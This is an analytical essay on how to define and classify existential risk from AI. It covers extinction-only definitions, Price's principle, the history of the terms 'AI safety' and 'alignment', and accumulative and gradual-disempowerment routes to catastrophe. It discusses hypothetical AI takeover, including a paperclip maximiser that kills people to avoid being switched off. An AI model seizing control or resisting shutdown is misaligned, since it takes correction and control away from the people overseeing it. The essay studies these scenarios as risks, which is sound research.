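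Suppose the expected value of humanity's future is 100 and extinction would reduce it to 0. If one assessor values a future under the dictatorship at 5, and overthrowing the regime would bring the value back to 100, the expected value after the takeover is 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 100, or about 6. The loss is 94, which makes the takeover an existential catastrophe at either threshold. Another assessor who values a future under the regime at 30 gets an expected value of about 31 and a loss of 69, which passes the 50% threshold but not the 90% one. The two assessors agree about the regime and its chances of survival but disagree about how much a life without political freedom is worth.

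A large loss of value is not quite enough to make a catastrophe existential either. Greaves imagines a sadist who creates an enormous number of people in this century and tortures them all, after which life returns to normal. With enough victims, the loss could equal that from extinction, even though humanity would have recovered. She regards such cases as unrealistic but suggests that one might exclude them by requiring permanence.

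Bostrom argues that we may be badly confused about what is valuable, so we have reason to preserve our ability to recognise value and steer towards it. This reasoning relies less on any particular picture of a good future. It applies to an AI system that took control and looked after people well. Some people might find that future attractive and others degrading, but nobody could correct it if it turned out to be a mistake. Objecting to it for this reason is still a judgement about values, since it ranks the freedom to change course above comfort, but people with very different ideals could share that judgement.

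### Extinction only

One way to avoid the problems with "potential" is to leave it out of the definition of existential risk. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) argues that people on both sides of the debate are vague about what they mean. Yoshua Bengio appears to use "catastrophic risk", "extreme risk" and "existential threat" as synonyms in an article warning of these dangers. Aidan Gomez, who criticised the attention to existential risk at an international summit on AI safety, moved between "existential threats", "doomsday scenarios" and "long-term risks". The paper proposes that "existential risk" should primarily mean the risk of human extinction, since the debate about AI is mostly about extinction, though it acknowledges that philosophers also count permanent collapse and irreversible dystopias.

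Limiting existential risk to extinction makes the term easier to apply, because most people know what extinction is and nobody needs a theory of humanity's potential to recognise it. This definition also fits the 2023 statement by AI scientists and executives, which refers only to "the risk of extinction".

An extinction-only definition excludes permanent disempowerment and lasting tyranny. Greaves had rejected such definitions two years earlier for this reason. She lists three outcomes that they miss: a nuclear war or pandemic that leaves a few survivors permanently at subsistence level, a totalitarian regime that uses advanced technology to control the whole world permanently, and climate change that drastically reduces the number of people the Earth can support. She argues that people who study existential risk worry about these outcomes at least as much as about extinction, so they need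 a term that covers them.

Her second argument concerns people who doubt that extinction would be so bad, perhaps because they care much more about preventing suffering than about creating happiness, or because humans do so much harm to other animals. Many of them would still regard a permanent global tyranny as a disaster on the largest scale, but an extinction-only category would leave it out.

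The proposal also leaves part of the argument about values unresolved. Suppose AI systems killed every human and then built their own civilisation. Humanity in the ordinary sense would be extinct, but Bostrom uses the word for all intelligent life that originates on Earth, which could include the machines. He would then have to ask whether their civilisation had any value. One of his examples of a flawed realisation is a rich future run by machines without conscious experience. Greaves adds that if another intelligent and sentient species replaced humans, this need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view. Kasirzadeh avoids the problem by keeping to "humanity", partly because most of the debate about AI does so.

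Vold and Harris looked for scholars who restrict existential risk to extinction and found only one, though two of the works they cite call this narrow definition the most common. Greaves has some sympathy with the complaint that "existential" is an odd word for outcomes in which everybody goes on existing. She answers that, if so, the broader category is still needed but should have a different name.

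That answer seems right, and the simplest solution is to say "extinction risk" when one means extinction. The narrow definition would be especially harmful if people combined it with the narrow sense of "ethical risk", because a permanent loss of human control in which nobody died would then count as neither an ethical nor an existential risk. A company could check for both kinds of risk and miss it.

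### The register on the grid

Only two of the four entries on the company's register, the biased hiring tool and the chatbot that encourages self-harm, fit easily into a single cell of Bostrom's 2013 grid. The pathogen and the takeover each span several rows.

| Outcome | Scope | Severity | Existential for Bostrom? | Extinction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring tool unfairly rejects a group of applicants | Local | Endurable | No | No |
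| Chatbot user dies by suicide | Personal | Crushing | No | No |
| Pathogen kills people in one city | Local | Crushing | No | No |
| Pathogen kills a tenth of humanity, and societies recover | Global | Crushing | No | No |
| Pathogen destroys civilisation, and survivors never rebuild it | Pan-generational | Crushing | Yes | No |
| Pathogen kills everyone | Pan-generational | Crushing | Yes | Yes |
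| AI system seizes control, and people regain it within ten years | Global | Up to crushing | No | No |
| AI system keeps control for good, and people live comfortably | Pan-generational | Disputed | Depends on what counts as potential | No |
| AI system kills everyone | Pan-generational | Crushing | Yes | Yes |

The chatbot death is as severe for the person who dies as extinction would be, and it sits at the other end of the grid only because of its scope. The comfortable takeover is harder to classify. If the quality of life stays high, the outcome is not "crushing" as the 2013 paper defines the word, although it may well destroy humanity's potential. Bostrom's older word, "terminal", fits better because it covers people who have irreversibly lost the chance to live the sort of life they aspire to. Most people presumably aspire to a life in which they have some say in how they are governed.

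The pathogen appears in four rows, although in each one the hazard is that somebody uses a model's advice to make a dangerous organism. The row depends on how easily the organism spreads, how many of the infected it kills, how soon doctors notice it and whether the survivors can keep farms and power stations running. Bostrom's 2002 list of extinction scenarios includes a "doomsday virus" that combines long latency with high mortality, so it could spread widely before anyone fell ill, but Vold and Harris use a large pandemic as an example of a global catastrophe that is not existential. The classification of a nuclear war also depends on its scale. Bostrom thinks that an all-out war between the United States and Russia might have qualified as existential, but that a smaller exchange between India and Pakistan would not, though it would be terrible for the cities it hit.

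The categories therefore sort outcomes, while most risk registers, including this one, list causes. An officer who writes "catastrophic" beside the pathogen has chosen one outcome and left out the others. Giving the entry even a rough probability for each category would be more accurate. The precautions don't need to be divided this way, because a model that reliably refuses to help design pathogens makes both a local outbreak and extinction less likely.

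## The argument for naming existential risk separately

If the same precautions make both a local outbreak and extinction less likely, extinction may not seem to need a name of its own. The case for giving it one has four steps:

1. Most readers take "ethical" in its narrow sense.
2. Organisations go by a risk's label when they choose who will handle it and how.
3. Outcomes that nobody can reverse need different methods, because nobody gets to learn from a first failure.
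4. So an organisation that labels an AI takeover an "ethical risk" will give it to the wrong people, who will use the wrong methods.

The company's ethics officer could deal with the biased hiring tool by auditing its decisions after release, correcting the bias and compensating the applicants it had rejected. If the takeover were listed under the same heading, the officer might plan to handle it the same way, by watching for problems and fixing them, but nobody would be able to fix anything after a takeover.

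### How well the steps hold up

Researchers' own usage gives some support to the claim that readers take "ethical" narrowly, though the question is an empirical one. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020), a research agenda for preventing human extinction, gives fairness, accountability and transparency as its examples of present-day ethics problems. But Andrew Critch has also used the word much more broadly. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020), he pointed out that many ways of destroying the Earth "don't happen like a car accident" and take years, and said that people often call the work of preventing them "ethics". The label would not mislead readers who use the word this broadly.

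The claim that organisations are guided by labels is also empirical, but it has less evidence. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) argues that the boundaries between fields determine which risks get priority, where funding goes, whose expertise counts and what regulation governments pursue. This is plausible, but the paper does not measure it. In *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI*, a blog post from October 2020, a writer who often thought about existential risk recalls assuming that solving "alignment", roughly the problem of getting an AI system to do what its user wants, would prevent an existential catastrophe. After hearing Critch distinguish safety from existential safety, the writer doubted that they could have framed the question properly before. One blogger's experience is weak evidence, and the misleading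 words were "safety" and "alignment" rather than "ethical risk", but this is the kind of effect that the argument depends on.

A separate entry on the register might help even if nobody misread the word "ethical", because someone would have to be responsible for it. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Critch describes a patient who gets a large medical bill because nobody obtained the insurer's approval. The doctor, the administrator, the insurer and the patient could each have checked, and none of them wanted this outcome, but preventing it was no single person's job. He expects existential disasters to happen the same way, when companies or countries fail to coordinate and nobody is accountable for the failure.

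The claim about irreversible outcomes rests more on reasoning than on data. Checklists for pilots and surgeons incorporate lessons from earlier failures, but nobody could write such a checklist for a disaster that can happen only once. A technique that works on today's systems may also fail on more powerful ones, and Critch and Krueger warn that it could give people a false sense of security in the meantime.

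Existential risk also requires a different standard of reliability. If a hiring tool makes one bad decision in a thousand, the employer can hear appeals. But suppose AI systems perform some operation a million times, and any one of those could cause an irreversible disaster. In a November 2020 post, Critch calculates that to be even 55% sure that all of them are safe, one must be about 99.99994% sure of each, since 0.9999994 multiplied by itself a million times is about 0.55.

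This step still depends on whether smaller failures would give warning, which is an empirical question. If people first lost control of AI systems in ways they could reverse, engineers could learn from those cases, and the ordinary methods would be more useful than the argument implies.

The conclusion also depends on two unstated assumptions: that the people who handle ethical risks lack the right methods, and that a different label would send the risk to somebody who has them. In the same post, Critch rated ten research areas on how much they help existential safety. Out of 10, he gave accountability 8 and fairness 6, but gave only 1 each to making systems robust to changing conditions and teaching them users' preferences. He reasons that companies already have commercial incentives to make products that are reliable and do what customers ask, but have much less incentive to manage the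 interactions of many people and many AI systems. He calls the scores entirely subjective, but if they are roughly right, specialists in AI ethics know a good deal that is relevant to extinction risk, and a company that moved responsibility for the takeover risk from its ethics officer to product engineers might be making a mistake.

Researchers could test much of this by giving risk managers the same description of an AI takeover under different headings, then asking who should handle it and what that person should do.

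### Price's principle

The philosopher Huw Price gives a reason for special treatment based on severity. In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) argues that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He thinks well-qualified people overlook this principle because it has no slogan like "correlation is not causation", and he offers his title as one. His main example of the mistake is a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI poses risks today.

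The principle is that the burden of proof should depend on how bad each possible error would be. Emergency rooms treat many healthy people as possible heart attack patients because missing a real heart attack is much worse than a false alarm. Criminal courts accept the opposite kind of error, letting some guilty people go to avoid convicting innocent ones. Since wrongly dismissing a danger of extinction would be the worst error of all, Price concludes that those who want to dismiss the danger have the heavier burden of proof.

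He uses commercial aviation to suggest how safe AI should be. There are about 100,000 flights a day, or 36.5 million a year. If three of them have serious accidents, the rate is about one in 12 million, which he rounds to one in 10 million. He calls this "a very crude upper bound" on the acceptable risk from AI that threatens the species. For comparison, NASA's managers aimed for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 Space Shuttle launches, while its engineers estimated the actual risk at about one in 100.

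One in 10 million is rightly called an "upper bound", because it would be a lax standard for extinction if only expected deaths mattered. A one-in-10-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 800 expected deaths. An airliner carrying 200 people with the same chance of a fatal crash has 0.00002 expected deaths per flight. To match that figure, the chance of extinction would have to be one in 400 trillion.

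It is also unclear what should count as a "flight". If the limit applies to the whole future development of AI, it is extremely strict. If it applies to each release of a powerful model, and companies release 100 a year, the total risk is about one in 100,000 a year and one in 1,000 over a century. Someone willing to board a plane with a one in 10 million risk might not want humanity to run a risk of one in 1,000.

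Nobody can estimate the risk of extinction by counting past cases, as airlines can with accidents. Price answers that the difference is one of degree, because risk managers often have to work with imprecise and contested expert judgements. He is right that they have no alternative. But the risk estimates of NASA's managers and engineers differed by a factor of 1,000 for a machine they had built and flown, so estimates for AI systems that do not exist yet could easily be wrong by more.

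A more fundamental worry is that the principle could forbid almost anything, since one can always imagine a disaster large enough to make a tiny probability matter. Philosophers call this "Pascal's mugging", after a story in which an unarmed stranger persuades someone to hand over a wallet by promising an absurdly large reward. Price accepts the objection as reasonable and says any practical answer will have to rely on the expertise of the people raising the alarm. He adds that the objection is hardly relevant to AI at present, because the probabilities people claim are "very far from tiny".

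He cites a 2021 survey on the Effective Altruism Forum for these probabilities, but one would expect high estimates there. A 2016 survey that Critch and Krueger quote is better evidence because it went to researchers who had published at a major machine learning conference. The median respondent gave a 5% chance, 500,000 times Price's limit, that AI able to outperform people at every task would have an extremely bad long-run effect, such as human extinction.

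This reply works against critics who compare AI risk to a mugger's promise, but it also means the principle adds little, because nobody needs an especially low threshold to worry about a 5% chance of extinction. The principle matters more to someone who puts the chance at one in a million, which is still ten times the threshold of one in 10 million. That person would have to show that the true figure was below the threshold, and it is hard to see how anyone could do this for a new technology. The principle may therefore still forbid too much, by requiring proof that nobody can give. Price's answer may be good enough for AI today, but it doesn't establish where the principle stops applying.

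None of this requires a particular name. An ethics officer could apply the principle under the heading "ethical risk", provided that the register recorded severity as well as likelihood. The right name also doesn't guarantee the right treatment, as Price's own example of the shuttle *Challenger* shows. Everyone involved knew that the seals on the shuttle's booster rockets were a safety matter. Engineers at Thiokol, the company that supplied the seals, had warned of a catastrophe six months before the launch in January 1986. The day before the launch, with freezing weather on the way, they argued for hours for a delay. NASA officials objected, Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers, and seven people died.

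### From "AI safety" to "existential safety"

People who worry about extinction have changed their vocabulary several times. According to *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*, an essay by a long-time member of the field, they adopted "AI safety" around 2015 to make their concern more respectable by grouping it with problems such as stopping self-driving cars from crashing. Critch told the Future of Life Institute that "AI safety" became a euphemism for preventing human extinction. He was not sure the euphemism was a mistake, because computer scientists at the time found it hard to discuss any bad outcomes of their work. But it led people to say that the navigation of self-driving cars "is not really AI safety", which baffles anyone who knows only the ordinary meaning of "safety".

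Fearnley and Habli start from safety engineering, which traditionally deals with harm to health, property and the environment. By that standard, existential risk is a recent addition to "safety", as are systemic injustice and damage to users' emotional wellbeing. They call this expansion "concept creep", a psychologist's term for how words for harm gradually come to cover more. Whether worries about bias diluted "AI safety" or worries about extinction took over an engineering term therefore depends on which earlier use of "safety" one starts from.

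Critch and his co-author David Krueger proposed "existential safety" in 2020 to end the confusion. They focused on extinction because it is fairly concrete and almost everybody wants to avoid it. The term also lets people discuss the problem without first agreeing on how likely it is. Another advantage, Critch writes in a comment listed in *All of Andrew Critch's Comments + Replies*, is that one can explain existential safety without bringing in effective altruism or longtermism.

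When limited to extinction, "existential safety" leaves out permanent tyranny and similar outcomes. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Critch put such outcomes under "societal-scale risk", so that people trying to prevent them would not have to argue about whether they were worse than extinction. But within two months he had widened the term in a November post, which defines AI existential safety as the prevention of risks "comparable to or greater than human extinction" in moral significance. This brings back the argument about values that the narrower definition had avoided.

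The meaning of "alignment" has drifted further. Researchers introduced the term for the problem of building an AI system that people could trust not to act against them. Then companies found that language models needed training before they would follow instructions, and "alignment" became the usual word for that training. *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, by the same writer as the essay on "AI safety", argues that the looser usage makes the situation look better than it is. When a company calls a model aligned, it may mean only that the model seems aligned to the company's staff. The first essay mentions a researcher who said "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff", and notes that five years earlier the same person might have said the opposite. By the time of the researcher's remark, "AI safety" had again become shorthand for existential safety, and political attacks on the word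 "safety" had prompted some rebranding as "AI security".

This history is a reason not to expect too much from a new name. "AI safety" and "alignment" caught on partly because people with no interest in extinction could use them, which is also why the terms stopped referring to it clearly. "Existential safety" may keep its meaning longer, since few people would use it for something like keeping a car on the road, but it also puts off the readers whom the milder terms were meant to reach.

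### "Accident risk"

Another suggestion, from the May 2023 LessWrong post *Proposal*, was to borrow a term from industry and describe the danger from an AI system with the wrong goals as a type of "accident risk". The post kept "existential risk" but added the new term because newcomers who hear that AI might kill everyone often assume that somebody would use it as a weapon. "Accident" makes clear that nobody would have intended the result, and it brings to mind car crashes and factory injuries, which are more familiar than science fiction. It also implies a standard of care. Factory owners cannot justify a dangerous machine by citing their good intentions or an expert's brilliant safety plan, and the post argues that AI developers should not be able to either.

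In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, Krueger (2023) argues that the word "accident" excuses developers too easily, because it makes an obvious danger they failed to take seriously sound unforeseeable. He also rejects "misuse", since almost nobody wants to destroy the world. He thinks most existential risk from AI is "structural", like climate change. Competition and weak rules lead people to accept some risk to everyone in return for a large benefit to themselves.

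Several readers defended the word "accident". They pointed out that people blamed Boeing for the 737 MAX crashes, and that the official commission on the Three Mile Island nuclear accident assigned plenty of blame. One thought "structural" was the word that excuses people, since it implies that no particular person or company was at fault. Another objected that "accident" sounds minor, since people use it for things like breaking a plate.

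The categories are also hard to keep apart in practice. Grace (2020), in *Misalignment and misuse*, imagines AI that gives one group of people what they want at the expense of distant or future resources that they do not care about. The AI has done what its users asked, so this is hardly a malfunction, but the users did not intend a disaster either. The term "accident risk" is useful for explaining to newcomers that the danger does not require malice. But it would be a poor substitute for "existential risk" as a heading on a register, because it describes how harm happens and not how severe it is, so it would also cover a minor fault in the hiring tool.

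### Consent and speculation

One objection to a separate name is that extinction is plainly an ethical matter. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Critch says that some people would accept a 1% chance of dying in exchange for doubling their lifespan, while others would find the idea frightening. Each person can make that choice for themselves, but a developer who takes a 1% risk of extinction makes it for everyone, including people who would have refused. The law punishes some behaviour of this kind. Price quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas, who cites reckless endangerment charges as an example of how society expects people to consider the consequences of their errors.

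Supporters of a separate name can agree with all of this. Airlines have a moral duty not to kill their passengers, and they fulfil it through engineers, inspectors and checklists rather than an ethics office. Still, the objection identifies a real danger. A company that moved AI takeover under a technical heading might stop asking who had agreed to the risk. Engineers may be able to estimate the risk of releasing a model, but they can't consent to it on other people's behalf.

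Critics also fear that an impressive name lends weight to speculation. Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, list this among the main complaints about the extinction statement, along with the distraction argument and the suspicion that companies were trying to avoid regulation. They borrow from a 1989 article the idea that people assessing existential risks can overlook real dangers or imagine ones that don't exist. The word "existential" does little to prevent the second error, since it indicates how bad an outcome would be but not whether there is good reason to expect it.

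Sætra and Danaher propose ordinary risk management as the remedy. They draw a risk matrix, a chart that sorts risks by likelihood and impact, and tentatively place extinction by runaway AI at low likelihood and very high impact. They place bias and discrimination at extremely high likelihood and lower impact. Listing a risk does not commit an organisation to fighting it. The organisation can tolerate the risk, reduce it, transfer it to others or stop the activity that causes it. For example, a company could acknowledge the extinction statement and decide to tolerate the risk for now.

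The matrix lets people name a risk without exaggerating it, as long as they fill in the likelihood honestly. Tolerating the risk is harder to defend. Under Price's principle, a company could do so only if it had good reason to think extinction extremely unlikely, and it would be tolerating the risk on behalf of everyone else.

### The politics of risk

Sætra and Danaher ask both sides to keep the evaluation of a risk apart from the politics of risk. For example, they would have people assess how likely an AI system is to seize control separately from who gains when governments spend their time on that possibility. Mixing the two leads to bad arguments, because a company might play up the danger of extinction to make its products look powerful and still be right about the danger. Price makes a related criticism of the *Nature* editorial, which compared talk of extinction to a magician's sleight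 of hand. He thinks decision-makers should ignore attacks on the motives of people who give warnings unless the attacks bear on the credibility of the advice.

But Sætra and Danaher recognise that the separation cannot be complete. Some critics hold that choosing which risks to measure already favours some people's concerns over others'. In the matrix, for example, bias has a lower impact "relative to extinction risk", so including extinction makes discrimination look smaller even though it harms just as many people. Sætra and Danaher doubt that a shared matrix would satisfy Gebru, who links the preoccupation with existential risk to an ideology rooted in eugenics. They see at most a slim chance that such critics would cooperate with the other side on a few common aims, such as audits of algorithms and bans on military AI.

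### Ethics washing

Critics use "ethics washing" to mean adopting ethical principles in order to look responsible and avoid binding rules. Sætra and Danaher do not use the term, but they describe the motive when they discuss why big technology companies might want to appear to regulate themselves. Critics of ethics washing agree that the word "ethics" narrows attention, but they worry mainly that it leaves out questions of power, rights and justice, not extinction.

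Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, who led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, forcefully stated this concern in *Science* in 2023, though their subject was the word "safety". In a passage that Fearnley and Habli quote, Lazar and Nelson say that years of research show how people use unchecked digital technologies to enrich themselves and gain power "at the expense of human rights, social justice, and democracy". They conclude that making AI safe must include protecting those values. Applied to "ethics", the same reasoning implies that a company has not dealt with its ethical risks if it has corrected the hiring tool's bias but left applicants no way to challenge a decision.

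This critique supports the claim that readers take "ethical" narrowly, but it counts against the proposed remedy. If extinction got its own heading, staff and budget, questions of power and rights would remain under the label "ethical", which companies find easy to satisfy. One could give those questions their own heading too, or put everything under "safety", as Lazar and Nelson's argument suggests. John Tasioulas, who directs Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, complained after the 2023 AI Safety Summit that "safety" had come to include "pretty much all values under the sun". Fearnley and Habli add that such a broad term makes it harder to see trade-offs between safety and other goals, and may encourage "safetywashing", where developers present general improvements in a model's abilities as progress on safety.

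Separate headings seem better than a single one, but the risks under them are connected. Critch and Krueger expect that if AI becomes powerful enough to affect the whole world, ethical problems in how people govern it could become existential safety problems, much as badly governed institutions can endanger the public now. Suppose nobody at a company has the authority to withdraw a model that its sales staff want to keep. An auditor would probably record this under "ethical risk" as a lack of accountability, but the person responsible for preventing an AI takeover would also need to know about it.

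## Whether smaller harms can add up to an existential catastrophe

Kasirzadeh has worked out in some detail how ethical problems could become existential ones. She contrasts two hypotheses. The decisive hypothesis is that an existential catastrophe from AI would be an abrupt, large-scale event that killed everyone or permanently ruined humanity's prospects. The accumulative hypothesis is that AI would cause many smaller disruptions that gradually weakened society, until a further shock caused an irreversible collapse.

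Her main example of the decisive kind is Bostrom's "paperclip maximiser", a superintelligent system whose only goal is to make paperclips. It kills people so that they can't switch it off, then turns their bodies into paperclips. A single system causes all the harm. For the accumulative kind, she points to climate change, where each emission seems minor but the total may do irreversible damage.

The hypotheses describe different routes to the same outcome, so an accumulative catastrophe would still be existential by Bostrom's definition. It could also meet Ord's requirement of a decisive event, if passing a point of no return counts as one.

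### From separate harms to collapse

Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative route with an imagined 2040. She calls the scenario "the perfect storm MISTER", after manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. It has roughly five stages:

1. AI causes separate harms. Personalised propaganda and deepfakes pollute public debate, criminals take over household devices, and governments, including democratic ones, watch their citizens. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025.
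2. Institutions weaken. People no longer share ways of checking whether something is true, and many censor themselves because they assume somebody is watching. The world economy has split into an American-led bloc and a Chinese-centred one.
3. The harms interact. Citizens resist surveillance, so governments increase it. People whom propaganda has fooled once become easier to fool again.
4. A shock arrives, in the form of an AI-driven cyberattack on power grids across three continents.
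5. Society collapses. Markets crash and riots spread, while old disinformation turns people against each other. Governments are too busy with their own crises to coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

She analyses this as a system of connected parts, mainly the economy, politics and the military. A disturbance in one part spreads to others and may grow as it spreads, as when one power station's failure cascades through a grid. Near a critical threshold, even a small disturbance can change the whole system. In the decisive case, one AI system can reach almost every part and nothing holds it back. In the accumulative case, many AI systems each disturb a few parts, and the disturbances reinforce each other.

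The "flash crash" of 2010, which Grey and Segerie describe, is a small real example of automated systems together doing damage that nobody intended. Trading programs reacted to one another's sales and caused a trillion-dollar fall in the market within minutes, but people then intervened and restored stability.

In theory, a modest shock should be enough to bring down a society that earlier harms have made fragile. But the shock in this scenario is a simultaneous attack on the power grids of three continents, which would be a disaster for a healthy society too. The scenario therefore doesn't show how much the earlier harms contributed to the collapse.

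The collapse is the other weak stage, because it has to be permanent. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that today's world is far more interconnected, and that COVID-19 showed how quickly a local crisis can become global. Interconnection explains why a collapse might spare no region, but not why the survivors could never rebuild. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that every step from an initial failure to a permanent loss must be justified separately. Human populations are spread out and live in very different circumstances, so some could probably adapt even to an unprecedented disaster.

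### Making other disasters more likely

*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) makes the more modest claim that AI could be what Ord calls an existential risk factor. This is a situation that may not be an existential risk itself but makes an existential catastrophe more likely, or makes people less able to respond to one. The usual example is a war between great powers. Humanity could recover from the war, but it might push the countries involved to use nuclear weapons or develop something worse.

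They argue that AI doesn't need human-level general ability to have effects of this kind, and that the AI of 2022 was already having them. Social media algorithms helped spread false claims about vaccines, and such claims could make a deadlier pandemic harder to contain. Rivalry over AI between the United States and China could increase the risk of nuclear war and tempt developers to neglect safety. AI surveillance could help a repressive regime stay in power.

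This argument requires less than Kasirzadeh's, only that AI makes dangers such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics worse, not that its smaller harms could bring down civilisation. But AI could make a danger worse by only a tiny amount. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen also connect AI to climate change, citing an estimate that training one language model produced 300 tonnes of carbon dioxide, as much as 125 round trips by air between New York and Beijing. The world emits tens of billions of tonnes a year, so that model's share of a year's emissions was roughly one part in 100 million.

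Their diagram of these links shows tension between states affecting five of six sources of existential risk, while the state's power over its citizens affects only one. They suggest that relations between states therefore deserve more research, but call such comparisons "speculative at best". That caution seems right, since one strong link could matter more than five weak ones. They also deliberately leave out most of AI's benefits, so the diagram can't show whether AI increases existential risk overall.

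A calculation with invented numbers shows how much a risk factor could matter. Suppose the chance of an unrecoverable collapse is 0.01% a year when institutions work well, and weakened institutions raise it to 0.1%. If the yearly chance is p, the chance of a collapse within a century is 1 − (1 − p)^100.

| Yearly chance of unrecoverable collapse (illustrative) | Chance over a century |
|---|---|
| 0.01% throughout | About 1% |
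| 0.1% throughout | About 9.5% |
| Rising evenly from 0.01% to 0.1% | About 5.4% |
| 0.1% for 20 years, then back to 0.01% | About 2.8% |

If institutions stay weak, the risk of collapse over the century is more than nine times as great. There is still about a 90% chance that no collapse happens, so a few decades without one would be little evidence about whether the risk had risen. Restoring the institutions after 20 years would remove about four-fifths of the added risk, as the last row shows.

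### Losing influence without a disaster

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe "gradual disempowerment", a route to existential catastrophe without a shock or a collapse. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they need people to function. If AI does the work instead, this dependence disappears. A government that raises its money from AI companies, for example, has less reason to care what its citizens want than one that relies on taxing their wages. Voting and consumer choice may continue but count for less.

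A loss of influence in one area can cause losses in others, because economic power shapes culture and politics, and cultural change affects how people spend and vote. Kulveit and his co-authors think the result could be permanent. In their view, making each AI system do what its designers intend would not prevent it, and nobody has a concrete, plausible plan that would.

Gradual disempowerment would have different warning signs from the danger Kasirzadeh describes. Someone watching for blackouts and market crashes could miss it entirely, because the economy might be booming. People sometimes treat the two dangers as the same. Chin, for instance, defines "gradual loss of control" as an accumulation of disruptions that ends in a critical event, but illustrates it with a scenario in which AI takes people's jobs until they can't afford to live.

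*Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, objects that disempowerment would require AI systems to collude against humans, which seems unlikely when American and Chinese systems would hardly collude with each other. The post expects "checks and balances forever", with many people owning AI. But disempowerment does not seem to require collusion. If rival companies each replace their staff because their competitors have done so, workers lose bargaining power without anybody planning it. The point about ownership is stronger, since people who own AI would still have money and some of the influence that comes with it.

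Participants in *Also very rough response*, a discussion on LessWrong, disagree about how far ownership would protect people. A critic of the gradual disempowerment argument thinks that people could have AI systems invest for them, as fund managers do now, and would keep their influence unless the systems were misaligned or a few humans took all the power. A defender replies that people don't necessarily control money collected in their name. Britain's tax office is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king has almost no say in what it collects or how the government spends it.

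Another participant objects that English kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I was beheaded after fighting Parliament, and James II was overthrown. That history looks more like a violent takeover than a gradual decline. The tax office example does show that formal ownership and real control can separate, but it is less helpful for judging whether whole populations would let this happen to them.

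### Whether society adapts

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks smaller harms would not add up to an existential catastrophe. He criticises Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group for including only feedback that makes matters worse and for treating the public as onlookers. New technology has often met organised resistance. English textile workers, the Luddites, attacked power looms in 1811 and 1812, and rioters broke threshing machines in the early 1830s. Unions already bargain and strike over AI, and many of the workers it threatens are highly skilled, which may help them organise. Jedlička also expects countries to take different paths. The European Union's worker protections, for example, might soften the effects of job losses.

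The criticism is slightly unfair to Kasirzadeh. In her account, citizens resist surveillance, although governments respond with more of it, and she allows for temporary recoveries. But she gives little reason to expect that society's efforts to correct itself will keep failing. *Also very rough response* raises a similar problem for gradual disempowerment. If the economy, culture and the state reinforce one another, and people have influence over all three now, why wouldn't that reinforcement help preserve people's influence?

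But resistance doesn't guarantee safety. The Luddites did not stop the power loom, and Jedlička accepts that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order for decades. A violent conflict over AI might even be the shock that causes a collapse. He also warns against survivorship bias, since only people whose societies survived can look back on humanity's narrow escapes.

Adaptation could also come too late. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) argues that when companies replace workers with AI, the savings can appear before the loss of skills and resilience does. For instance, a company that stops hiring beginners may not notice a problem until its experienced staff retire.

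AI can also help societies adapt. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025), a proposal for measuring how well societies could cope with advanced AI, mentions AI-enhanced cyber defence as protection against attacks that AI makes easier. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026), which extends that framework, adds that resilience is always resilience to a particular threat. A country could become faster at restoring electricity after an attack while its citizens became less able to agree on who had won an election. Treating "systemic resilience" as a single quantity that AI reduces hides such differences.

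There are good examples of harms that compound and of societies that adapt, but nobody has measured which effect is stronger for AI. The accumulative hypothesis is therefore plausible, but there is no reliable estimate of its probability.

### What would count as a critical threshold

The hypothesis also assumes a point beyond which society cannot recover. Kasirzadeh lists factors to consider in setting this threshold, including past cases, expert opinion and continuous monitoring, but leaves the task to others. She hopes that computer simulations will help to develop the hypothesis. Without a defined threshold, the hypothesis is hard to test, because a supporter can always say that society has not collapsed because it has not yet reached the threshold.

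One possible measure is the speed of recovery. Some ecosystems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach collapse. Researchers could check whether power grids, markets and hospitals are taking longer to recover from disruptions of similar size. If recovery became faster as AI use spread, that would count against the hypothesis, at least for those systems.

Sienicki and Sienicki offer a clearer test for disempowerment, which they count as existential only if humanity permanently loses its influence over the direction of civilisation, along with any realistic way of getting it back. Handing decisions to AI does not meet this test if people can still overrule the system, replace it or reform the institution that uses it. A government could check part of this by asking whether its tax office could operate for a month without AI. If it could not, that would show dependence but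 not a permanent loss, since the office could hire and train people again. It would be much more worrying if the office no longer had the authority to do so.

### What "existential" still excludes

Existential risk would be useless as a category for setting priorities if it included every harm that could weaken society. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) shows how far the category can stretch. The paper uses Kasirzadeh's distinction to argue that declining shared prosperity, impaired learning and unequal access to AI could have cascading effects that end in "catastrophic transitions". Perhaps they could, but one could say the same of bad schools or expensive housing.

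Kasirzadeh limits her hypothesis to "critically significant" social risks and acknowledges that not all social risks have existential implications, but she gives no threshold, so it is unclear which ones qualify. It is more useful to distinguish existential risks from existential risk factors. Unequal access to AI is not an existential risk, though it may be a risk factor. Anyone who calls it a risk factor should be able to explain how it leads to a permanent loss and roughly how much it adds to the risk.

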